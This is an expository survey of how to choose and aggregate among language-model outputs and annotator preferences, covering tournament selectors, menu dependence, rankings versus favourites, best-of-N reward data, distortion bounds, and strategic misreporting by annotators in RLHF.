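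Researchers compared tournament formats on a chess task in which a model reads an unfinished game and completes the last move with a legal square. GPT-5.2 produced eight answers to each of 300 problems.

| Selector | Comparisons per problem | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one answer | 0 | 57.3% |
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
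| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

Perfect selection stops at 80% because the other problems had no correct answer among the candidates. Single elimination closes 56% of the gap between no selection and perfect selection, and the round robin closes 81%, a difference of 17 problems out of 300. Guan and Du's conclusion that single elimination captures most of what the full set of comparisons can offer is therefore generous. Whether the improvement is worth four times as many comparisons depends on how much a wrong answer matters. The round-robin result also comes from only one task and one generator. On a second chess task, where models proposed the best move, double elimination scored highest of the three formats with fewer comparisons for Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowest for GPT-5.2.

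The draw made little difference to average scores. With five random brackets, accuracy on the legal-move task ranged from 68.7% to 71.3%. Guan and Du explain that most problems have several correct answers among the candidates, so a bad draw for one of them leaves the others in the tournament. Answers to particular problems can still change while the average stays steady, which matters to a user who asks only one question.

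Their experiments also separate the effect of comparing answers from that of asking about different aspects. On the legal-move task, the same verifiers reached 70.0% when they compared answers and 62.0% when they approved or rejected each answer on its own. But a tournament with five general judgments of "which solution is better?" per match reached only 61.7%. On problems from a mathematics competition, the general comparisons did clearly worse than separate approvals by aspect, at 69.3% against 78.0%. Comparing answers therefore helped when the verifiers had specific questions to settle, but general comparisons did not make up for the lack of those questions.

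### Does the pick change when options are added?

A judge that compares two answers at a time sees only those two, so adding a new answer cannot change its judgment of an old pair. However, its judgments can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A judge that sees all the answers at once and gives each a probability cannot produce a cycle within that set, but the probabilities may change when answers are added or removed.

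Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, an online service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. In one task, Jev sorted customers' messages to a bank into categories. The researchers first offered it the correct category and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

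Jev's top choice changed in 5–6% of messages when the third option was unrelated, random or similar to one of the first two, and in 15% when the third option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Among messages where both original options had been serious contenders, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. Some of these changes may not be inconsistencies, because Jev sometimes gives slightly different probabilities to identical requests, and switching to the new option itself would not violate any consistency condition.

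The main test was stricter and checked whether the odds between the two original options stayed fixed when a new option was added. Rajput and colleagues call this requirement "independence of irrelevant alternatives", though it is neither Arrow's condition nor contraction consistency. If the odds stay fixed, the winner stays the same unless the new option wins, but the odds can change a lot without changing the winner.

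Adding an irrelevant news topic, to which Jev gave at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation between calls. With 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects, the typical factor was about 2.8, and accuracy over all messages fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Sen's defence of menu-dependent choice, that a new option can carry information, does not apply here because a news topic contains no information about a bank customer's message.

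In the paraphrase test, adding a near-copy of the wrong answer lowered the correct answer's average probability only from 66% to 64%, because the paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong answer it resembled. If every option had a fixed strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the paraphrase were as strong as the original wrong answer, the correct answer's probability would have fallen to about 49%. Dependence on the other options was helpful here, since rewording a wrong answer should not make the correct answer much less likely.

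As a remedy, Rajput and colleagues also tried asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option and choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes". This removed nearly all the dependence on the menu but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. A different model that scored each option independently was also stable, but on the harder messages it lost more accuracy than Jev as the menu grew. A developer who makes choices more consistent across menus can therefore make them worse.

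Buchanan and Foster found a milder effect in their portfolio test. Adding a third portfolio with worse return and risk than either original could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of those two was more stable, so the change could affect the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent between them.

### Making the choices consistent

Karnysheva and colleagues use a language model's comparisons to build a choice function that must fit an ordering with ties. They ask the model about each pair of options in both orders. If the model picks the same option both times, that option wins. If the answers conflict, the two options tie.

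In one version, each option gets a point for every win and half a point for every tie. These scores are computed once from the full list, and the function picks the highest-scoring option from any menu. In the other version, two options count as equally good if they are in a cycle, meaning each can reach the other through a chain of comparisons in which every option beats or ties the next.

Both methods give a three-way tie for a, b and c, and both can contradict the judge's preferences. With d included, b has two points and a has one, so the scoring method picks b from {a, b}, although the judge prefers a in a direct comparison. The chain method ties all four drafts, so it accepts both a and b. It can also erase preferences where there is no cycle. If a judge prefers pie to mousse but can't choose between brownies and either of them, the chain method treats all three desserts as equal.

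Comparing every pair to build a full ordering makes sense when the same options keep returning. In Karnysheva and colleagues' example, an assistant picks something useful for rainy weather from an umbrella, a raincoat, a jacket, a laptop and a set of keys. Asking about each of the ten pairs in both orders takes twenty questions, and the resulting ordering determines the choice from any of the 31 menus that can be formed from the five items. Best-of-n generates new answers for every prompt, so the ordering would serve for only one menu, and the scoring method would reduce to a round robin.

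### Returning a set of answers

A selector can also report the set of all answers with a reasonable claim to be best. Alqithami studies two such sets from voting theory. One is the top cycle, which is the same as the Smith set when no pair ties. The other is the uncovered set, which is never larger than the top cycle. It contains every answer that no other answer covers. One answer covers another if it beats the other answer and everything the other answer beats. When one answer beats all the others, both sets contain only that answer.

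The clumsy draft d is in the top cycle but not in the uncovered set. Draft c covers d because it beats d and also beats a, the only answer that d beats. This leaves a, b and c in the uncovered set.

Finding these sets from incomplete or noisy comparisons is difficult. Alqithami trained a neural network to predict the uncovered set in simulated tournaments. With 24 options, training aimed directly at the set raised the overlap between the predicted and true sets from about 0.63 to 0.67 on a standard 0-to-1 measure, but the network recovered the exact set only 1.16% of the time. An exact set is much harder to find than one good member because a single wrong comparison can add or remove several members.

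A developer who has to show one answer can pick the one with the most wins in a full round robin, without identifying the uncovered set. That answer is always in the set, because an answer that covers another has at least one more win. In the four-draft example, the uncovered set is a, b and c, and b and c tie for the most wins.

The set is more useful when the system doesn't have to choose an answer immediately. It could run more comparisons among the remaining candidates, or show the user both the friendly conversation and the letter to the landlord. However, when Alqithami tested 36 collections of human preferences, the set contained more than one option but not all of them in only three. In the other 33, it contained either a single winner, which a round robin would also have found, or every option.

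## What is lost when only the winner is recorded?

A selector that returns one answer discards the information from its comparisons about the others. Information can also be lost earlier, when annotators name only their favourite response instead of ranking them all. Either loss can occur without the other, since a developer can collect full rankings and return only a winner, or collect only favourites and still rank the responses by how many people chose each one.

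### What a favourite reveals

Four responses have four possible favourites but 24 possible rankings. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Recording the favourite gives at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and recording the full ranking gives at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking shows which response is preferred in all six pairs, but the favourite shows this only for the three pairs that include it. Both differences grow quickly with the number of responses.

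| What the annotator reports | Most bits | Pairs settled | Comparisons it may take | Equivalent number of separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite of 4 | 2.0 | 3 of 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ranking of 4 | 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Favourite of 9 | 3.2 | 8 of 36 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Ranking of 9 | 18.5 | 36 of 36 | 19 | 12.3 |

The last column shows how many comparisons of random pairs, each by a different annotator, would estimate the responses' scores equally well. It assumes that the responses are of about equal quality and that rankings follow Luce's model, in which a ranking is a series of choices, each made from the responses not yet ranked. A choice among k responses contributes 1 − 1/k units of statistical information. A ranking of four therefore contributes 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.9 units, while a single comparison contributes 1/2.

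Picking a favourite from nine responses shows that it beats each of the other eight, but this gives less information than two separate comparisons because the same response wins all eight pairs. Ranking all nine takes a little over twice as many comparisons as picking the favourite and gives nearly seven times as much information.

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. The developers then split each ranking into pairs. The pairs preserve every comparison in the ranking, but a reward model fitted to the pooled pairs does not account for which comparisons came from the same person.

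### The groups behind the answers

That link between verdicts matters when annotators belong to groups with different tastes. The three noisy-neighbour answers, from mild to tough, are patience, conversation and letter. Suppose half the annotators score them 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Each annotator compares one pair, choosing with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Patience beats conversation 88% of the time in the first half and 12% of the time in the second, or 50% overall. The other two pairs also split evenly. A population that was indifferent between all three answers would produce the same data.

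*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses two mirror-image groups like these to prove that one comparison per person cannot identify the groups, however many people take part. It then shows that asking each person to name a favourite out of three answers is enough. In the divided population, patience and the letter get 44% each and conversation gets 12%. In the indifferent population, each answer gets a third.

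Their positive result restates a 2012 theorem from econometrics. It assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary from person to person. Under mild conditions, and with enough variety in the responses, knowing each person's favourite out of three is enough to determine how the weights are distributed across the population. Raheja and Pochhi credit the result to other researchers and say it shows that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. But the theorem doesn't require anyone to rank the two responses they reject.

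According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are also enough under mild conditions, so a menu of three is not the only solution. In the divided population, about 40% of people would prefer the letter to conversation and conversation to patience, compared with 25% in the indifferent population. The developer has to record that both verdicts came from the same person, which pooling the pairs fails to do.

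*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one response may be more likely to like another. People's favourites out of three responses can reveal these correlations, which pairwise data cannot. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among x, y and z. If y and z are near-copies, x is the favourite of about half the population, and y and z are each the favourite of about a quarter. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each is the favourite of a third. Favourites out of three can therefore expose near-copies like the clumsy draft that distorted the Borda count.

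Favourites from small menus can even replace rankings of three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity

P(x ≻ y ≻ z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(y is the favourite of the three).

Among three responses x, y and z, everyone who prefers y to z either ranks y first or ranks x above y. Subtracting the people who rank y first leaves those who rank the responses in the order x, y, z. A developer can therefore work out how common each ranking of three responses is without asking anyone for a ranking.

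This stops working with four responses. Suppose half of a population ranks them a, b, c, d and the other half b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them a, b, d, c and the other half b, a, c, d. For every possible menu, each response is the favourite of the same share of people in both populations. But people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population, and d to c in the second. We can tell the two populations apart only if we have full rankings or several answers from each person.

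Knowing the groups can change which answer a developer should return. Chidambaram and colleagues train one copy of the model per group. They repeatedly estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices, and then retrain every copy on all the choices, weighted by those probabilities. They then combine the copies into one policy that limits the largest regret of any group, where regret is the average reward a group loses compared with its own best policy.

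In the divided population, if the system always returns the letter, the group that prefers mild answers loses 4 points. If it always returns conversation, each group loses 2. Every pair is tied in the pooled comparisons, so they give no reason to choose conversation, and conversation comes last in a count of favourites.

### Training data from best-of-N picks

Developers also build comparison data from winners. A judge picks the best of N sampled responses, and the dataset records it as preferred to one of the others and omits the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Rattana Pukdee, Maria-Florina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar analyze what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs. The rejected response is usually either a random one from the same batch or the worst one, which takes a further judgment to find. When a judge picks the best of four responses, the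 choice ranks the winner above each of the other three, but the dataset keeps only one of those comparisons.

The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response comes from a separate draw. In the earlier best-of-2 example, a wins 5/9 of the batches, b 3/9 and c 1/9, while a separate draw is equally likely to be any of the three. Pairs that record a as better than b are therefore 5/3 times as common as pairs that record b as better than a. The latter arise when b wins a batch that doesn't contain a, and the separate draw is a. These pairs contradict the judge, but the Bradley-Terry model still fits the data exactly. Its scores rank the responses in the same order as the judge does, and they are the same scores that make penalised training reproduce best-of-2.

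When both responses come from the same batch, the better one wins every recorded pair, so a larger gap between their scores always fits the data better. The data therefore determine only the order of the scores. Limits on the reward model determine the size of the gaps, which penalised training uses.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, under such limits, the learned gaps approach those from separate draws as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst.

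A larger N widens the gaps between scores, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. With separate draws, and if no single response is common, a response at the 90th percentile of quality scores higher than one at the 50th by (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5), which is about 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16.

When only the winner is recorded, many pairs of responses hardly ever appear in the data, which Pukdee and colleagues call a loss of connectivity. Two responses from the lower half of the quality range can form a pair only if the whole batch comes from that half. This happens a quarter of the time with a batch size of N = 2, and almost never with N = 16. Pairing the best response in each batch with the worst narrows the data further. With few possible responses and a large N, almost every pair consists of the best possible response and the worst.

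In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 gave up to 10% higher accuracy than N = 8, but larger values of N did better when pairs were scarce. Larger N also did better with few pairs in a test using responses from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, and small N never overtook it. In that test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required the model to generate twice as many responses.

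A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N options. Pukdee and colleagues give the number as about log₂ N, which is the number of rounds, and this is part of why they recommend a large N when human labels are scarce. At N − 1 comparisons each, the 2,048 picks from 16 would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the equally accurate dataset with N = 2. The recommendation suits tasks where people can spot the best option at a glance, such as choosing among images, better than tasks where they have to read 16 long answers.

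Which responses are sampled also matters. The gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, sampling more low-scoring responses made the reward model more accurate, and sampling more high-scoring ones made it much less accurate. Responses just above the harmful ones in quality help a reward model learn where harm begins.

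### How much utility can a rule miss?

Even a full ranking leaves out how strongly people feel. Researchers measure the possible damage by a rule's distortion, which compares the option it picks with the best one available:

distortion = the largest possible value of (total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the chosen option).

Distortion is a maximum taken over every set of utilities that could have produced the recorded preferences. A distortion of 1 means the choice is certainly the best, and a distortion of 4 means another option could be worth up to four times as much.

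Suppose each annotator divides 12 points among a, b and c, and the developer never sees the points. Annotators 1 and 2 keep their usual rankings (a, b, c and b, c, a), and annotator 3 now ranks them c, b, a. A developer who knows only the favourites sees a three-way tie. If the developer picks b, then in the worst case annotator 1 gave all 12 points to a, annotator 2 gave each answer 4, and annotator 3 split theirs evenly between a and c. Then a has 22 points and b has 4, a ratio of 5.5. Picking a or c carries the same risk. A developer with the full rankings knows that annotator 3 puts a last, which rules this case out. The worst remaining case for b is that c has 16 points and b has 4, so b's distortion falls from 5.5 to 4.

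The benefit of rankings can be much larger if the rule may choose at random. Suppose there are 16 answers and 15 equal-sized groups of people, each with a different favourite. Everyone ranks the remaining answer, a compromise, second. Every person again divides the same number of points. The table shows the lowest worst-case ratio that a developer can guarantee.

| What the rule returns | Favourites only | Full rankings |
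|---|---|---|
| One answer | 121 | 113 |
| A probability distribution | 8 or more | About 2.1 or less |

Rankings barely help when only one answer can be chosen, because they don't show whether people value the compromise almost as much as their favourites or not at all. A probability distribution over answers can cover both possibilities by giving the compromise half the probability and dividing the rest among the 15 favourites. A developer who knows only the favourites cannot do this, because the data don't identify the compromise.

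Reward models have a further problem because their data usually consist of pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that nobody can learn the average reward across users from anonymous comparisons. Suppose two thirds of annotators slightly prefer y, giving it a utility of 0.1 and y′ a utility of 0, while the others strongly prefer y′, giving it 1 and y 0. Then y wins about two thirds of accurate comparisons, but y′ has five times its total utility. The comparisons would look the same if the majority's preference were strong and the minority's slight.

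Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility training methods can miss for this reason. They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with every gap in utility multiplied by η, so a larger η means more reliable annotators. If each annotator makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about η/2 when η is large. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, RLHF has a distortion between roughly η and a multiple of η². The game-based training of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion, η/2.

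Reliable annotators make the worst case worse because their weak preferences look like strong ones. When η is 50, an annotator picks the better response 99.3% of the time for a gap of 0.1 and almost always for a gap of 1. When η is 1, annotators make more mistakes on small gaps than on large ones, so the choice frequencies carry some information about strength.

With the penalty, the comparison is with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model. Halpern and colleagues report that game-based training keeps its guarantee for any reference model and any size of penalty. Gölz and colleagues report that with the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, and that it has no limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution.

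These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility RLHF loses on ordinary data, but they do help separate the two kinds of loss. The method with the best possible guarantee returns a distribution and never ranks the responses, so in this setting the loss comes from what annotators did not report. Asking annotators for more information can help. Halpern and colleagues mention that even the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they prefer the response.

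### Majority voting and ranked voting over sampled answers

A language model can also act as the voter. In self-consistency, the model solves a problem several times and the system returns the most common final answer, so it counts only one answer from each attempt. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, instead asked models to end each attempt with a ranking of possible answers. They combined the rankings from eight attempts by instant runoff, Borda count or reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

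In one of their examples, three attempts rank the answers a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. If only first places count, a and c tie. Instant runoff removes b and then elects c by five votes to three, but the Borda count and reciprocal rank both choose a. The attempts form a Condorcet cycle, in which most rank a above b, b above c, and c above a, so the lower places break the tie, but which answer wins depends on the rule.

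The next table gives the average accuracy of three small models from 2024 on six question sets covering common sense, school science, algebra, general facts, dates and unscrambling words.

| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda count | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.5% | 65.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 54.3% |

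Ranked voting raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied by task. For Llama, reciprocal rank raised accuracy on algebra problems from 61.8% to 71.3% but on common-sense questions only from 73.5% to 74.5%. The Borda count slightly lowered Llama's accuracy on date questions. Ranked voting also outperformed best-of-n with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on average by less than 2 points for Llama and about 5 for Qwen.

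Some of the gain may come from the new prompt rather than the voting rule. Ranking every option forces the model to consider each one, which may improve its first choice. The three ranked rules use the lower places in different ways, yet their averages for each model are within about 1 point of each other, while majority voting is at least 2 points behind them all. This suggests that the prompt contributed to the gain. A direct test would take the same ranked attempts and count only their first choices. If that vote did as well as the ranked rules, it would mean that producing the full ranking helped the model reason, but that the system didn't need the lower places to choose an answer.

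### When the runner-up matters

Returning only one answer loses nothing if nobody needs the others later. People most often need them as a fallback, when a filter blocks the chosen answer or a program finds an error in it. With a reward model, the scores already exist, so keeping the runner-up takes no extra computation.

In a randomly drawn knockout among 16 answers, the losing finalist is the second-best answer only 53% of the time, even with a perfectly consistent judge, because the best answer may have eliminated the second-best in an earlier round. But the second-best answer can lose only to the best, so it must be one of the four that the winner beat. Three more comparisons among those four are enough to find it.

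A stored ranking does not always give the right fallback. With the clumsy draft d included, the Borda count ranks c first and b second. If a filter blocks c and the system recomputes the count without it, the other three answers tie. The original ranking puts b ahead partly because of where annotators placed c, which the system can no longer send.

The best answer on a menu may still be too bad to send. Neither a winner nor a ranking of the answers shows this by itself, but a developer can add a refusal to the menu as another option. Suppose the judge ranks a first, the refusal second, and b and c below it. If a filter then blocks a, the system should refuse, but a system that had ranked only the answers would send b.

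Even the complete collective ranking is a poor record for an audit. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 combinations, but a rule reduces these to at most 13 collective rankings, or to three possible winners. An auditor needs the individual ballots to tell whether a vote was close or whether the rule ignored a unanimous preference, and can also use them to recompute the result under a different rule.

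When new candidates arrive, the developer can keep only the current winner and compare each new response with it if the rule satisfies path independence and always picks one option. This does not work with the Borda count. In the colours example, blue beats red by three votes to two when they are the only options. If the developer discards red before green arrives, blue beats green and stays in first place, but a Borda count of all three colours would have put red first.

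A reward model has a harder task because, as Dai and Fleisig point out, it must score responses that no annotator has seen. Neither the winner nor a ranking of old responses determines where a new one belongs, so the model has to learn which features make a response better or worse. Comparisons among losing responses are part of the evidence for that, and a record of winners leaves them out.

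## Is a rule that only picks a winner easier to manipulate?

The annotators in the earlier examples reported their preferences honestly. An annotator who cares which response wins may do better by lying.

Suppose five annotators rank three responses to a prompt. Three rank them a, b, c and two rank them b, a, c. The Borda scores are eight for a, seven for b and zero for c, so a wins. The two annotators who prefer b can change the result by reporting b, c, a, even though neither thinks c is better than a. The scores are then six for a, seven for b and two for c, so b wins. If only one of them lies, a and b tie at seven.

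A reward model fitted evenly to all pairs ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, so the same lie works on it. Each of the two annotators has to change only one label, the one that compares a with c. The labels then match those of the colours example, with b in place of red, a in place of blue and c in place of green, and the fitted model scores b about 0.31 above a. A developer who sees only the labels cannot distinguish this lie from the colours example, where the two people reported their real preferences.

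This lie doesn't work under majority comparison, since a still beats both b and c by three votes to two. But rules that follow majorities can be manipulated in other ways. Suppose a rule returns a in the noisy-neighbour cycle. Annotator 2 ranks the answers b, c, a, so a is their last choice. If they report c, b, a instead, c beats both other answers by two votes to one. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must then return c, which annotator 2 prefers to a. If the rule returns b or c from the cycle, the annotator who ranks that answer last can manipulate it in the same way.

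### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that looking for a better rule of this kind is hopeless. Under their theorem, a rule must be a dictatorship if it meets four conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of strict rankings.
- It always returns exactly one option.
- At least three options can win, each under some combination of rankings.
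- It is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

Here a dictator is someone whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. An annotator who compares two responses therefore has no reason to lie if the developer uses the label only to choose between those two. The incentive to lie appears when the developer pools labels from many pairs into one set of scores, since a label comparing responses a and c can then help a third response, b.

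The theorem guarantees that someone could gain by lying under some combination of rankings. It doesn't show that such combinations are common, or that the person would know enough about the rankings others report to find a lie that works.

### How a condition on choice alone brings Arrow back

In 1977 Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved a version of the theorem that uses a monotonicity condition instead of a condition about lying. Monotonicity requires that if x wins, it keeps winning when people revise their rankings, as long as nobody moves another option from below x to above it. A rule respects unanimity if it returns an option whenever everyone ranks that option first. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any strict order, a rule that always returns one option and satisfies both conditions must be a dictatorship.

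Every strategyproof rule satisfies this condition. Suppose one person revises their ranking in the permitted way and the winner changes from x to y. If they originally preferred y to x, they could have gained by reporting the new ranking. If they originally preferred x to y, they still do after the revision, and could gain by reporting the old ranking. In either case the person could gain by lying, which is impossible under a strategyproof rule. The argument extends to several people by changing their rankings one at a time.

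The Borda count fails the condition. When the two annotators report the ranking b, c, a, response b wins. If they move a above c, they still rank b first, but a wins.

To see where the dictator comes from, we can build a ranking from the rule's choices. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each person's order between them, and see which one the rule chooses. It cannot choose a third option z. If it did, everyone could move x into first place without putting any new option above z, so z would still have to win even though everyone ranked x first. The result also doesn't depend on how people order the options below x and y, because reordering those doesn't put any of them above the winner. The comparison of x and y therefore depends only on how each person ranks x against y, which is Arrow's independence condition.

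These comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose everyone moves x, y and z to the top of their list and the rule returns x. If z then drops below the other two, x still wins, so x beats y. The same argument with y dropped shows that x beats z. In any set of three options, one therefore beats the other two, so the comparisons form a complete and transitive ranking. By Arrow's theorem, that ranking has a dictator. The dictator's favourite must always win, because if some other option y won, y would still win after everyone moved both to the top, and the ranking would place y above the dictator's favourite.

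A group that needs only a winner is still bound by Arrow's theorem if it also requires that nobody can gain by lying. Contraction consistency and path independence place no limits on a group with a single menu. Strategyproofness does, because it compares the choices a rule would make from the same menu under different reports, and those comparisons are enough to recover a ranking. A group can still avoid a dictator by using the Borda count or ranked pairs, but some people will then sometimes have a reason to misreport.

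### Does returning a ranking help?

A ranking includes a winner, so anyone who changes the winner has changed the ranking too. In the example with five annotators, the honest Borda ranking is a, b, c. After the lie it is b, a, c, the order the two liars prefer.

Knowing how someone ranks the options isn't enough to tell whether they gain from a new collective ranking, because that depends on how they compare whole rankings. An annotator who ranks b, c, a might care only about which response comes first, or only about keeping a last. Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proposed a cautious definition in 2014. They count a lie as successful only if the new collective ranking is between the old one and the liar's true ranking. This means it agrees with the true ranking on every pair where the old one did, and on at least one more.

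The Borda count also fails this test, as the five annotators show. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that conflicts with the fewest pairwise preferences, passes it if ties always go to the ranking that comes first in some fixed order. But the definition leaves out some lies that matter. In the noisy-neighbour cycle, the Kemeny rule has a three-way tie between the annotators' own rankings. If the tie goes to a, b, c and annotator 2 instead reports c, b, a, the collective ranking becomes c, a, b. This lie doesn't count as successful, because annotator 2 prefers b to c, and the old ranking placed b above c while the new one doesn't. But the top answer has moved from annotator 2's last choice to their second, so they gain if the developer shows users only the top answer.

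A rule that returns a ranking is therefore at least as vulnerable to manipulation as the rule that returns only the top option in that ranking. It may be more vulnerable, because people may also want to change the order of the lower options.

### Sets of winners and lotteries

Someone comparing sets of winners has to decide what a set is worth. An optimist judges a set by its best member and a pessimist by its worst. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved in 2000 that if a rule returns sets and neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, there is one person whose favourite is always in the set. The theorem assumes that there are at least three options, that people may report any strict ranking, and that each option is the only winner under some reports.

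This is much weaker than dictatorship, since everyone can have the privilege at once. A rule that returns every response that at least one person ranks first meets all the conditions. But it may return nearly the whole menu, leaving the developer to choose among the responses.

A more selective rule returns the top cycle. It returns all three answers from the noisy-neighbour cycle, but only c after annotator 2 falsely reports the ranking c, b, a. The lie helps annotator 2 if they judge a set by its worst answer, which improves from a to c, but hurts if they judge it by its best, because b is no longer possible. Jerry Kelly proposed comparing two sets only when everything in one is at least as good as everything in the other. Neither set is better by that standard, so the lie doesn't count as a successful manipulation. Felix Brandt has shown that nobody can manipulate the top cycle in Kelly's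 sense when preferences are strict.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers lottery rules under which nobody can raise their expected utility by lying about their ranking, whatever utilities they assign to the options consistent with that ranking. Every such rule is a random mixture of rules that each either consult a single person or choose between two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must return a unanimous favourite with certainty, only random dictatorship remains.

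One such mixture picks an annotator and a pair of responses at random and returns whichever of the two that annotator prefers. Each response's probability is therefore proportional to its Borda score. An annotator's lie about a pair matters only if the rule draws that annotator and that pair, in which case the rule returns the response the annotator likes less. When all five annotators report honestly, the probabilities are 8/15 for a, 7/15 for b and 0 for c. If the two who like b best report b, c, a instead, b stays at 7/15, a falls to 6/15, and c, which they like least, rises to 2/15.

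Choosing a response at random in proportion to Borda scores is thus strategyproof, although choosing the response with the highest Borda score is not. But the lottery can return a response that everyone ranks below another. If everyone ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, it returns b a third of the time.

Maximal lotteries don't meet Gibbard's standard. In the noisy-neighbour cycle, annotator 2's lie changes the outcome from an equal chance of each answer to c for certain. If b is worth 10 to annotator 2, c is worth 9 and a is worth nothing, the lie raises annotator 2's expected utility from 6.3 to 9. If c is worth only 2, the lie lowers it from 4 to 2. Brandl and Brandt assume a different way of comparing lotteries, under which annotator 2 is indifferent, because an equal draw from the three answers is as likely to give annotator 2 something better than c as something worse.

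### Do annotators have a reason to lie about scores?

Dai and Fleisig call strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" for RLHF because there are very many possible responses and the output is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They state this in one sentence and give no proof. The idea is plausible because an annotator sees few comparisons, doesn't know which responses the model will later produce, and rarely decides anything alone.

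Producing scores instead of only a winner can also help an annotator who lies. Most individual votes leave an election's winner unchanged, but almost any label moves the scores a little, and penalised training responds to small changes. With a β of 0.1, widening the gap between two scores by 0.01 raises the odds of the better-scoring response over the other by about 10%. Some lies remain effective even when there are many possible responses, because a reward model generalises from features. For example, an annotator who always marks down a certain tone also lowers the scores of responses in that tone that no annotator has seen.

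In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who misreport to steer the final policy. They assume each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In one example, annotator 1 values only the first feature and annotator 2 only the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

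If both are honest, the combined weights favour a, which gives each annotator a utility of 1/2. Annotator 1 can instead answer as though they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first. The false weight cancels annotator 2's real one, and the system chooses b. Annotator 1 now gets 3/4 and annotator 2 gets nothing, so total utility falls from 1 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in one existing method for combining annotators' preferences, a single strategic annotator can reduce total utility from near its maximum to almost nothing by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about.

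They also prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total utility, even with unlimited data. Their proof turns training problems into elections and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A method that always follows one annotator may leave everyone else with nothing, and if a method chooses between two fixed responses, both may be bad.

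Random dictatorship does guarantee 1/k when utilities are never negative, since each person has that chance of getting their favourite. It may do no better in the earlier case of 15 groups and a compromise. If everyone values the compromise almost as much as their own favourite and the other favourites not at all, random dictatorship achieves only about a fifteenth of the utility the compromise would.

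To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept that annotators will have a small incentive to lie. They assume the developer can adjust each feature of the policy's average response independently. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error, and combines them by taking the median for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within those margins.

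The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the last annotator claims 50. The average would rise from 2.7 to 17.7.

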